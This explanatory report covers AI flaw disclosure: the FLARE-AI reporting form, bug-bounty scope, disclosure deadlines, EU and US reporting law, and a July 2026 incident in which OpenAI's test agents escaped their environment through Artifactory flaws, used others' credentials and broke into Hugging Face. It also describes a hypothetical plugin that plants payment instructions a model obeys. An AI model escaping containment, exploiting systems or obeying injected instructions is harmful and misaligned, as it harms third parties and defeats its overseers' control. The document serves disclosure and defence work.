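An attack on one provider's model may work on another's, so reporting it to one company may not be enough. Transluce's policy allows it to notify other developers who may be affected. An older Anthropic statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, called for model developers to disclose significant risks to one another. But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

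### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

A 2025 paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for distributing reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of that system. Its designers first compared twelve existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

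The twelve systems had little in common. One asked for at most seven pieces of information and another for 53. Three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Only two asked whether the flaw was already public, although recipients called this critical for deciding what to handle first. Most systems recorded the model's name but not how the user had reached it, which for an agent means which harness was used. Developers told the researchers they need this detail because the same Claude model can behave differently on Anthropic's website and inside a product such as Cursor.

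FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the answer to the third is yes, the normal process stops and the form directs the person reporting the flaw to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The first two answers determine which other questions appear. Six fields are required, and a full report has up to thirty.

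FLARE-AI then produces a report that other software can read. The reporter can just download it, or send it to any of several dozen developers, security agencies and databases. If the report names a model, FLARE-AI adds that model's developer and other relevant organizations to the list of recipients. It stores no reports by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unrepaired flaws that someone could steal.

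The published results concern the form's usability. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and their complaints about unclear terms and missing "unknown" options led to changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI brings in more reports or speeds up repairs, and they leave flaws that spread through a supply chain to future work. Anyone who reports P through FLARE-AI must still work out which harnesses contain it.

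### Legal protection and what the programmes exclude

Testing someone else's system can break the law or a contract even when the tester means well. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a company can still sue. A *safe harbour* is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules.

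Such a promise covers only the company that makes it. To test the bookkeeping agent fully, a researcher might need permission from M's provider, H's developer, P's owner, the firm and the bank. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports about risks from MCP in its Safety Bug Bounty, but testers must also obey the terms of any third party involved, so a plugin's terms can still ban security testing.

Transluce may give no advance notice to developers that offer no safe harbour or have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives developers a reason to promise researchers protection, though their users bear some of the risk if a flaw becomes public before it is fixed.

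Finders can also do damage. Andrew Bird's agent, by its own account, tested a flaw in his gym's booking system by cancelling another member's place. CERT/CC advises a vendor in the gym's position to consider separately whether there is a flaw to repair and whether the finder's conduct was itself a security incident. It recommends leniency towards people who come forward, since punishing them may discourage future reports.

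A programme's exclusions matter as much as the protection it offers. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers. It accepts a prompt injection only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold spares staff from investigating flukes, but if 1,000 agents read a planted instruction that works 20% of the time, about 200 will follow it. A fairer test would consider the success rate together with the damage and the number of agents exposed. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google defines four categories of prompt attack and admits three to its vulnerability programme.

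A vendor can still act on a report that its reward programme excludes. CERT/CC advises vendors to fix any flaw they can, even when the report falls outside their stated scope. If the flaw is in another company's component, it advises the vendor to refer the finder to the supplier or contact the supplier directly. LangChain could have followed this advice by passing the reports it rejected to the developers who build harnesses with its library.

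### AI-found flaws and shorter deadlines

AI models now also find flaws in ordinary software, including the kinds of library that agents depend on. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities across 281 open-source projects by 22 May. By 2 November, the total was 5,087 across 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026). As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had patched 629 of the vulnerabilities.

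Many of the 5,087 reports were recent, which partly explains the low share of patches. But even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, at least 967 of those earlier reports, about 60%, would still have had no known patch more than five months later, well past a 90-day deadline. Some reports may have been mistaken, and maintainers may have decided that others didn't need a fix.

Disclosure is limited by how quickly people can check flaws and how many reports maintainers can handle. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 and confirmed 94% of them, but only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports without that outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had earlier encouraged Anthropic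 to send everything in bulk. A volunteer who maintains a plugin alone would probably prefer fewer, more certain reports. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reports that companies' security teams and open-source projects are both overwhelmed.

The laboratories have responded differently:

| Policy | Usual wait before publication |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, for flaws reported before 2027 | 90 days |
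| Anthropic, for flaws reported from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if critical or high severity, otherwise 45; sooner if a patch appears |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No fixed deadline; usually waits for the vendor's consent |
| Transluce, 2026 | Up to 60 days for security vulnerabilities; case by case for behavioural flaws |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a vendor that is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, which may be extended by another seven. If a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It also promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. It generally waits 30 days after a patch appears before releasing the full technical details. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure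 policy* (2025) has no such timetable, but OpenAI may publish without consent if the vendor is unresponsive or careless, or if attacks have begun. Both companies have people review most findings before sending them.

The argument for shorter deadlines is that other people have similar tools and may find the same flaw. If an attacker has a 0.5% chance each day of independently finding a given flaw, the chance of finding it is 36% over 90 days and 14% over 30. But publishing an unpatched flaw reveals it to every attacker at once. A shorter deadline therefore protects users only if it makes vendors work faster, or if users can defend themselves without a patch. Anthropic's figures suggest that many maintainers will miss a 30-day deadline unless they get help, which is presumably why it sends a suggested patch where it can.

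Agents add another delay, because a repair may have to pass from an SDK to the harness and then to the deployer. If each of the three takes two weeks, the deployer is safe after 42 days. Anthropic's extra 30 days after a patch would cover most such chains, but only if the SDK's maintainers produce the patch. For patterns that affect many projects, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information they need before publication, but it doesn't promise a set amount of time.

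### Whom to tell about plugin P

Suppose the bookkeeping firm hires a consultant, who finds the hidden instructions in P's answer. Someone is already using them to steal money, so a long embargo would protect nobody. Under ordinary CVD, the consultant would first write to P's new owner, the vendor of the faulty product. That could be a mistake here, because the owner may have planted the instructions. If P runs on the owner's server, the owner could switch back to clean answers within minutes and destroy the evidence.

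The consultant should save P's answer, the version number and the session log, then tell H's developer, who can reach the template's other users fastest. Next, on the same day, the consultant should report the flaw to a coordinator such as CERT/CC and to any marketplace that distributes P. The coordinator can look for other harnesses that include P and can approach P's owner without revealing who complained. If the evidence points to an intruder rather than the owner, the consultant should also tell the owner at this stage, since only the owner can withdraw the update for everyone at once.

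The third report goes to M's provider and includes the full prompt and the results of repeated runs. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 reruns produced the wrong payment, enough to meet a 50% threshold like OpenAI's. The provider can search other customers' traffic for the same text and block it while working on the model.

The CVEs would cover only part of this. P's altered version may receive a CVE, which H's template would share. If H by default lets an agent pay any sum without approval, and its documentation doesn't make this clear, that setting should count as a separate vulnerability. Under a policy like OpenAI's, M would probably get no CVE for obeying the instructions.

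H's developer should publish a warning as soon as it confirms the problem, naming P and the bad version even if nobody yet knows who wrote the hidden instructions. The warning should leave out their exact wording, because another attacker could copy them into a different plugin and M would still follow them.

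## Who told whom in the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through a flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, which stores and supplies software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory. The agents also used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. Four companies therefore had something to disclose, and at first none of them knew everything that had happened.

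OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and also operated the agents that had found and exploited them. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the person who reports a flaw is not the attacker who exploits it.

### The timeline

Most of these dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The others come from the companies' announcements and from news reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
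|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get internet access through Artifactory; around this time an OpenAI team notices some unauthorised access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the tests, and the on-call team lets them continue |
| 5 July | While investigating an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken over its copy of Artifactory |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw to JFrog |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
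| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public but does not name Artifactory |
| 27 July | JFrog releases a patch and publishes 13 CVEs; Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline |
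| 28 July | OpenAI names Artifactory; Modal confirms that the agents used a customer's application |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the earlier exploitation at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 12 August | JFrog publishes 25 more CVEs |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Some dates differ between sources. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the notice to JFrog under 8 July, but among steps the company had already taken, so the notice could have been given on 6 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, uses Hugging Face's start date of 9 July for the attack. Willison (2026) says it started on "Thursday 8th", but 8 July was a Wednesday. The agents took over the application on Modal on 9 July and first got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so the sources may be dating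 different stages.

Forlini also credits OpenAI with naming Artifactory first, on 28 July. JFrog's own post about the incident has an earlier date, 27 July.

### What OpenAI knew before it told anyone

OpenAI wrote to JFrog just one day after it began investigating the outage. But the agents had been exploiting the reported flaw since 26 June and had first used Artifactory to reach the internet 41 days before OpenAI wrote. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

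OpenAI's agents had found several flaws and were sharing them with one another, but the company could not report them until a person noticed. The usual disclosure deadlines do not cover this delay, because they start when the vendor receives a report.

Telling JFrog also did nothing to stop the agents. OpenAI removed a shared credential, blocked the known routes and restarted its tests on 7 July, with Artifactory still in place. A day later the agents were out again by another route. After the second discovery, OpenAI stopped the tests and removed Artifactory from that research environment. If it had done so on 5 July, the agents would have needed another way to reach Hugging Face. A company whose own system is exploiting a flaw has to stop that system as well as report the flaw, whereas an ordinary finder can report it and wait for the patch.

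### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the intrusion ended. The company reported that an autonomous agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but said it had found no tampering with its public models. It said it did not know which model had powered the agent, and did not yet know whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It had already closed the entry points, hired outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

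OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to its own agents. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

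Each company therefore needed the other's evidence to make sense of its own. A shared coordinator might have matched the evidence sooner, but OpenAI had not yet started looking for outside victims when Hugging Face published.

OpenAI went public the day after making the connection. OpenAI (2026) described the flawed product, JFrog's Artifactory, only as a proxy and cache for software packages. Leaving out the name was normal practice because JFrog had not yet patched all the flaws. But Artifactory's users went six days without a name to search for, even though the description was specific enough for an attacker to draw up a short list of products.

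The first announcement also left out the takeover of Artifactory that OpenAI had found on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reported that the public learned about it at Black Hat. OpenAI could have mentioned an earlier escape without naming the product. It may not have worked out how the two events were connected by 21 July, but it knew the earlier one had happened.

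Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The announcement did describe the models' abilities at length and invite defenders to apply for access to them. By 24 July, OpenAI was promising a technical report but giving no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing resources for cyber defence (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

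Hugging Face published its full account 11 days after its first notice, while OpenAI took 36 days. OpenAI had more to reconstruct, because the activity on its side went back to the spring. It also held most of the records and had the most reason to present events favourably. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, examined the models' behaviour and published a separate report. OpenAI arranged both reviews, so they are weaker evidence than an inquiry by an outside authority would have been, but stronger than OpenAI's account alone.

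### How fast was JFrog?

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that vendors must now repair flaws immediately. It warns that a flaw found by a model is "a gift to attackers" if the vendor leaves it unfixed for weeks.

JFrog's own record is mixed. The flaw OpenAI reported on 6 July seems to be CVE-2026-65616, whose description matches OpenAI's. JFrog published that CVE 21 days after the report. The fix is in version 7.146.27, while most of the flaws published that day were not fixed in the same series until 7.146.34. Customers who kept up to date therefore probably had the fix before JFrog disclosed the flaw. Customers who had postponed the update had no warning until then that it mattered for security.

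OpenAI had reported the flaw behind the second escape by 21 July, and JFrog released its main patch on 27 July. GitHub Security Lab (2024) reported an earlier Artifactory flaw to JFrog on 29 July 2024, and JFrog fixed it in seven days. JFrog's pace in 2026 was good and well inside the customary 90 days. It was not obviously faster than in 2024, but fixing many flaws at once is harder.

On 5 August JFrog added that OpenAI had been running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory by 6 July, within two days of the outage, but says it blocked the vulnerable routes rather than patching them. The agents then got out through a flaw that was still open. If JFrog meant the second discovery, on 19 July, the public patch came eight days later, though OpenAI may have received a private fix sooner.

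### Was the embargo too long?

CERT/CC advises publishing whatever help is available once attackers are using a flaw. Whether that advice applied on 6 July depends on whether OpenAI's agents count as attackers. JFrog treated the flaw as not publicly known, and there is no public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI was exploiting it then. On that view, an early announcement would have created a risk of attack by revealing the flaw.

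But OpenAI did not control what its agents did with their discoveries. By 13 July the agents had put material for an attack on Artifactory in a publicly accessible account, which OpenAI had to clean up a week later. OpenAI had also protected its own copy of Artifactory with temporary measures that other companies could have used. JFrog could have sent those measures privately to customers who ran Artifactory themselves, without describing the flaw publicly. That would have carried some risk of a leak, but less risk than a public warning.

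### What JFrog's advisories left out

The companies also gave different numbers of previously unknown flaws. OpenAI at first mentioned one, while JFrog mentioned several. Of the CVEs that JFrog published on 27 July, Willison counted eight credited to OpenAI's staff in the release notes, while it-daily's *JFrog Confirms Zero Day Attack Involving OpenAI Models* identified at least three. These figures need not conflict, because OpenAI said on 28 July that its models had used one flaw to reach the internet and had found others during the company's review. Its August report described several Artifactory flaws that agents had exploited at different times.

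Customers could not have worked out from JFrog's advisories which flaws OpenAI's agents had exploited. Most of the one-line summaries give only a type of weakness and the affected versions. it-daily noted that JFrog had also not disclosed which version OpenAI was running or what access an attacker needed first. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921* lists an OpenAI employee as the finder, but not whether an agent had already used the flaw. JFrog did warn in its release notes for the July patch that several flaws could be critical in combination if a company allowed anonymous access (JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*). Four days later the Dutch cyber security centre published its own advisory, which referred readers to both OpenAI's account and JFrog's (NCSC's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026)).

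CVE-2026-66384 shows why the missing information matters. JFrog published it on 12 August with a "medium" rating, so a busy customer might reasonably have put off fixing it. Two weeks later, OpenAI revealed that an agent had exploited it in July. CISA added it to its list of known exploited flaws the next day, according to SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384*. JFrog had worked with OpenAI to reproduce the reported flaws, so it was well placed to ask which ones the agents had used and to pass that on.

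OpenAI says CVE-2026-66384 was part of a separate attack on its own systems that did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. The Stack's news report *JFrog Artifactory attackers are minting admin keys* added to the confusion by describing it as the flaw that let the agents escape.

The Stack wrote mainly about another Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-82329, which JFrog patched on 28 August. JFrog called it an "authentication weakness" that might give an outsider administrator powers. The Stack thought this was "underplaying it", because the flaw was trivial to exploit. Attackers were using it by 1 September. JFrog did not credit anyone with finding the flaw, and OpenAI's report does not mention it, so no public evidence links it to OpenAI's agents.

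Four days is a short time to install an update, and JFrog has since published less. By mid-September it had put new releases for customers who run Artifactory themselves behind a login. When it fixed several serious flaws on 26 October, it withheld the CVE numbers until it had finished a disclosure review, to protect customers who had not yet upgraded. These changes make it harder for attackers to compare the old and new code, but they also make it harder for security teams to judge whether an update can wait, unless the notes behind the login are fuller than the public ones.

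### Modal's customer and the other accounts

Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July mentioned an unnamed hosting provider, and the next day Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that it was Modal. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* called Modal the second company that OpenAI's agents had hacked, but Bubna said that a customer had published an application that let anyone on the internet run code in it, and that Modal's own platform had stayed secure. Hugging Face amended its timeline on 29 July to match his account, which OpenAI's August report also supports.

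Bubna's statement to Axios left out the customer's name and the date Modal learned of the intrusion. The agents had begun using the application on 9 July, 19 days before Modal commented. A hosting company has a good reason to protect its customer's identity, but it is also the party best able to reach that customer.

The agents also used other people's accounts. On 28 July OpenAI put the number in the Hugging Face incident at four, each on a different service. The agents relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI added that agents had accessed "a few accounts" during other evaluations. It reported nothing else as serious as the intrusion into Hugging Face.

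The August report names Modal but calls another affected service only "Organization 1". It also reveals that on 26 May, more than six weeks before the main intrusion, agents in unrelated research used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI's first recorded contact with Hugging Face about either event was on 17 July.

OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services directly. The account holders depend on those services to pass the warning on. They need it even if the agents did no damage, because the agents had found the account holders' credentials on the open internet, where anyone else could find them too.

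## When does the law require a repair or a report, and from whom?

Three days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Zick (2026), a lawyer at Foley Hoag, asked in *When AI Becomes The Hacker* whether a company must notify anyone when its AI causes a breach on someone else's systems, and found no clear answer. One major reporting duty has taken effect since then. From 11 September 2026, a company that sells software in the European Union must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its product. Other laws set their own triggers and deadlines for personal data, very large AI models and companies listed on a stock exchange. Each law uses a different test to decide who must report, and the duty often doesn't fall on the company that knows most.

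### Who is a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, even indirectly. Most of its duties fall on the *manufacturer*, meaning whoever develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. The product can be free, but it must be supplied as part of a commercial activity. Free software can meet this condition if its maker uses it to sell other services, or requires users to provide personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

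The European Commission adopted guidance on the CRA on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but the law firm Lewis Silkin expects the national authorities to follow it. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, the guidance treats a company that assembles components into a new product and sells it under its own name as the manufacturer of the whole product, even if it bought every part. In the bookkeeping case, H's developer is therefore responsible for the template, including plugin P. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that a manufacturer that builds in an open-source component is responsible only for the security of the finished product, not for the component's own compliance.

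Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market also becomes a manufacturer of the modified part, or of the whole product if the change affects its overall security. The bookkeeping firm set up its agent for its own use, so it is not a manufacturer. It could become one by adapting the agent and selling it to other bookkeepers.

### Does the CRA cover a hosted model or agent?

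The guidance treats software as a product only if users obtain it and run it on their own systems. According to a passage Lewis Silkin quotes, letting people use a program on someone else's server doesn't by itself make the program a product. So a harness that the firm installs on its computers is a product, but an agent that people use only through a web browser normally isn't.

The CRA makes an exception for *remote data processing*. It covers a remote service together with the product it serves if the product could not perform one of its functions without the service, and the product's manufacturer either designed the service or took responsibility for its design. If one company makes both a harness and the hosted model behind it, the model seems to meet both conditions. In the bookkeeping case, another company makes model M, so M remains outside the CRA. On this reading, the CRA would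 cover a Claude model when someone uses it through Anthropic's own installed coding tool, but not when they use it through Cursor.

A plugin that runs only on its owner's server can fall outside the law in the same way. It is also unclear whether the law covers a model that people download. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) repeat the legal definition of software as the part of a system that consists of computer code. The program that runs a model is clearly code, but the model's weights are a list of numbers and may not meet that definition.

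The CRA leaves other cloud services to the NIS 2 Directive, which requires medium-sized and larger cloud providers to give an early warning within 24 hours when an incident significantly affects their service. When M follows an instruction hidden in a plugin's answer, M's servers are working normally and nobody has broken into them, so NIS 2 is unlikely to require a report either.

### The duty to repair, and to tell the maintainer

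The CRA's repair duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. If H's template still allowed an agent to pay any sum without approval, its developer would have to justify that default in a written risk assessment. Manufacturers must also deal with vulnerabilities, including those in components, throughout a *support period* of at least five years, unless the product will be in use for less time.

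The CRA does not set a repair deadline in days. The manufacturer must act "without delay" and must distribute security updates promptly and generally free of charge, according to the copy of the annex at cyberresilienceact.eu. A manufacturer that cannot make its product comply must withdraw or recall it.

Article 13 also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation. Voluntary disclosure practice already encourages this, but under the CRA a company that patches its own copy without telling the maintainer risks a fine. In the dispute over MCP's software kits, manufacturers that had fixed the flaw in their own products would have had to share their fixes with the MCP maintainers. The maintainers could still have replied that the kits worked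 as designed. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for intended behaviour, but Article 13 gives manufacturers no way to make an unpaid maintainer act on a report.

According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance exempts a manufacturer from reporting upstream if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about the flaw, if the component has no maintainer, or if the manufacturer no longer relies on the original maintainer for fixes. These exceptions matter for P because its new owner may have planted the hidden text. An owner who did so would already know about it, but H's developer would have to confirm this, and asking the owner is unlikely to confirm it. The safer course is for the developer to remove P from the template or maintain a separate copy, so that it no longer relies on the owner for fixes.

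The repair duties apply to a product already on the market before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. Most updates won't count as substantial modifications, although one that adds a new way for outsiders to reach the product might. The reporting duties apply to older products even if nobody modifies them, and they continue after the support period ends. So the developer of a harness released in 2026 might have to report an attack on it in 2030 without having any duty under the CRA to repair it.

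### The reporting clocks

Article 14, the part now in force, has two triggers. The first is an *actively exploited vulnerability*, meaning a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. The second is a *severe incident* affecting the product's security. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it could let malicious code run in the product or on a user's systems.

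| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Fuller notice | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notice |

The reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page explains that a manufacturer files once and the CSIRT passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available. A manufacturer with no base in the EU reports in the country of its authorised representative. If it has no representative, it reports in the country of its main importer, or of its main distributor if it has no importer. If it has none of these, it reports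 in the EU country where it has the most users.

According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the first warning need only identify the manufacturer and the product, give the report a title and state whether it concerns a vulnerability or an incident. For an incident, it must also indicate whether the manufacturer suspects unlawful or malicious acts. The manufacturer adds the nature of the flaw and the available defences at 72 hours.

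The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. The CRA sets no deadline in hours for this, but a CSIRT may warn users itself if the manufacturer is too slow. A CSIRT may also delay passing a report to other countries while the parties coordinate a disclosure.

The July attack on JFrog's Artifactory, which customers can install on their own servers, would have tested these definitions if it had happened after 11 September. OpenAI's agents used the flaws without OpenAI's permission, but it is doubtful that a test agent pursuing a high score is a "malicious actor". The severe-incident rule evidently does not require malice, because the early warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects it. JFrog would therefore probably have had to report the takeover within 24 hours of learning about it, and to tell affected customers that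 someone had exploited the product, which its July advisories had not made clear.

Attackers were exploiting JFrog's next serious flaw, CVE-2026-82329, by 1 September, shortly before the 11 September deadline. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer need not report a flaw if it knew before then that attackers were using it.

The same guidance requires a manufacturer to report a flaw in a component only if attackers have exploited it in that manufacturer's own product. If ten harnesses contain P and attackers have exploited it only in H, H's developer must report and the other nine developers may do so voluntarily. This spares the authorities thousands of identical reports after a flaw like Log4Shell, but an authority that wants to know which other products contain P will have to ask.

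Fines for breaking the manufacturer's duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can be fined for missing the later ones. To make reporting less risky, the European Union also provided that notifying does not by itself increase a company's liability.

### Open-source stewards and volunteers

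An *open-source software steward* is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. The Linux Foundation, which hosts MCP, probably qualifies. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps develop, and severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. The CRA exempts stewards from fines.

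Article 14 already applies, but Article 24, which extends it to stewards, doesn't apply until 11 December 2027. ENISA's August FAQ listed stewards among those who must meet the deadlines, without mentioning the later date. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page, which mentions a 4 November upgrade to the reporting website, now includes them only "once applicable".

Under the CRA, a person who publishes free software without earning money from it is neither a manufacturer nor a steward, and so has no reporting duty. This exempts volunteers like Lasse Collin of XZ Utils, who could not have handled reporting around the clock. It also exempts an individual who took over P and gives it away, but an owner who sells P is a manufacturer. A package registry does not become a distributor merely by hosting free software, so a marketplace like ClawHub may have no duty either, depending on how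 it earns money.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on providers of *high-risk* systems. These include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as hiring or judging people's creditworthiness. Paying invoices is not a listed purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

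Article 25 determines who counts as the provider when several companies contribute to a system. A deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it, substantially modifying it, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the bookkeeping firm began using its agent to assess whether private clients should get credit, it could become a provider. H's developer would then have to supply information and technical help, unless it had already clearly specified that H must not be turned into a high-risk system. Harness developers can therefore avoid much of this duty by including that restriction in their terms.

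The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and access it needs from them. Suppliers of free open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models are exempt. The exemption would cover many plugins, so a provider could have a contractual right to information about M but not about P.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a *serious incident* to the authority in the country where it occurred. The term covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it finds a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and normally within 15 days of learning about the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for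 a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first, and do so immediately.

These rules have little practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU's member governments gave final approval in June 2026, delayed the high-risk obligations, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 is in a different chapter and appears to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026, but it depends on a classification that doesn't apply yet.

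Providers of general-purpose models got no such delay. Since August 2025 they have had to give companies that build on their models documentation of what the models can and cannot do. Article 55 also requires providers of models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

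A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, specifies how many days "without undue delay" allows. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the provider learns that its model was involved. M's provider could learn this late, because it sees prompts and answers but not the firm's bank statement.

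### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

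Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

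Even the Hugging Face intrusion fits this list poorly. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth category might apply, and only if the agents deceived OpenAI rather than merely evading it.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach but shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. Neither state's law requires a company that builds a harness or plugin on someone else's model to report, however many customers it has. In California, it may still report through the state's channel, which is open to the public.

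In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise this gap. They argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of an agent's risk, and that a law should consider how independently the agent acts, where it runs and which tools it can use. They also want incident reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what happens after people download it. They cite a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto of a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The worm used openly available models running locally, so no model provider would have seen its prompts.

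The argument about visibility is strong, and it applies to hosted models too, as the position of M's provider shows. Widening the duty to every harness and plugin maker would be harder to justify if they had to report every mistaken tool call. A workable rule would need a threshold of harm far below California's $1 billion but above everyday error. Matias and Zhang warn that there are no agreed standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents, and that the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive not to report. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strict rules on investigators' conflicts of interest.

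### Personal data and listed companies

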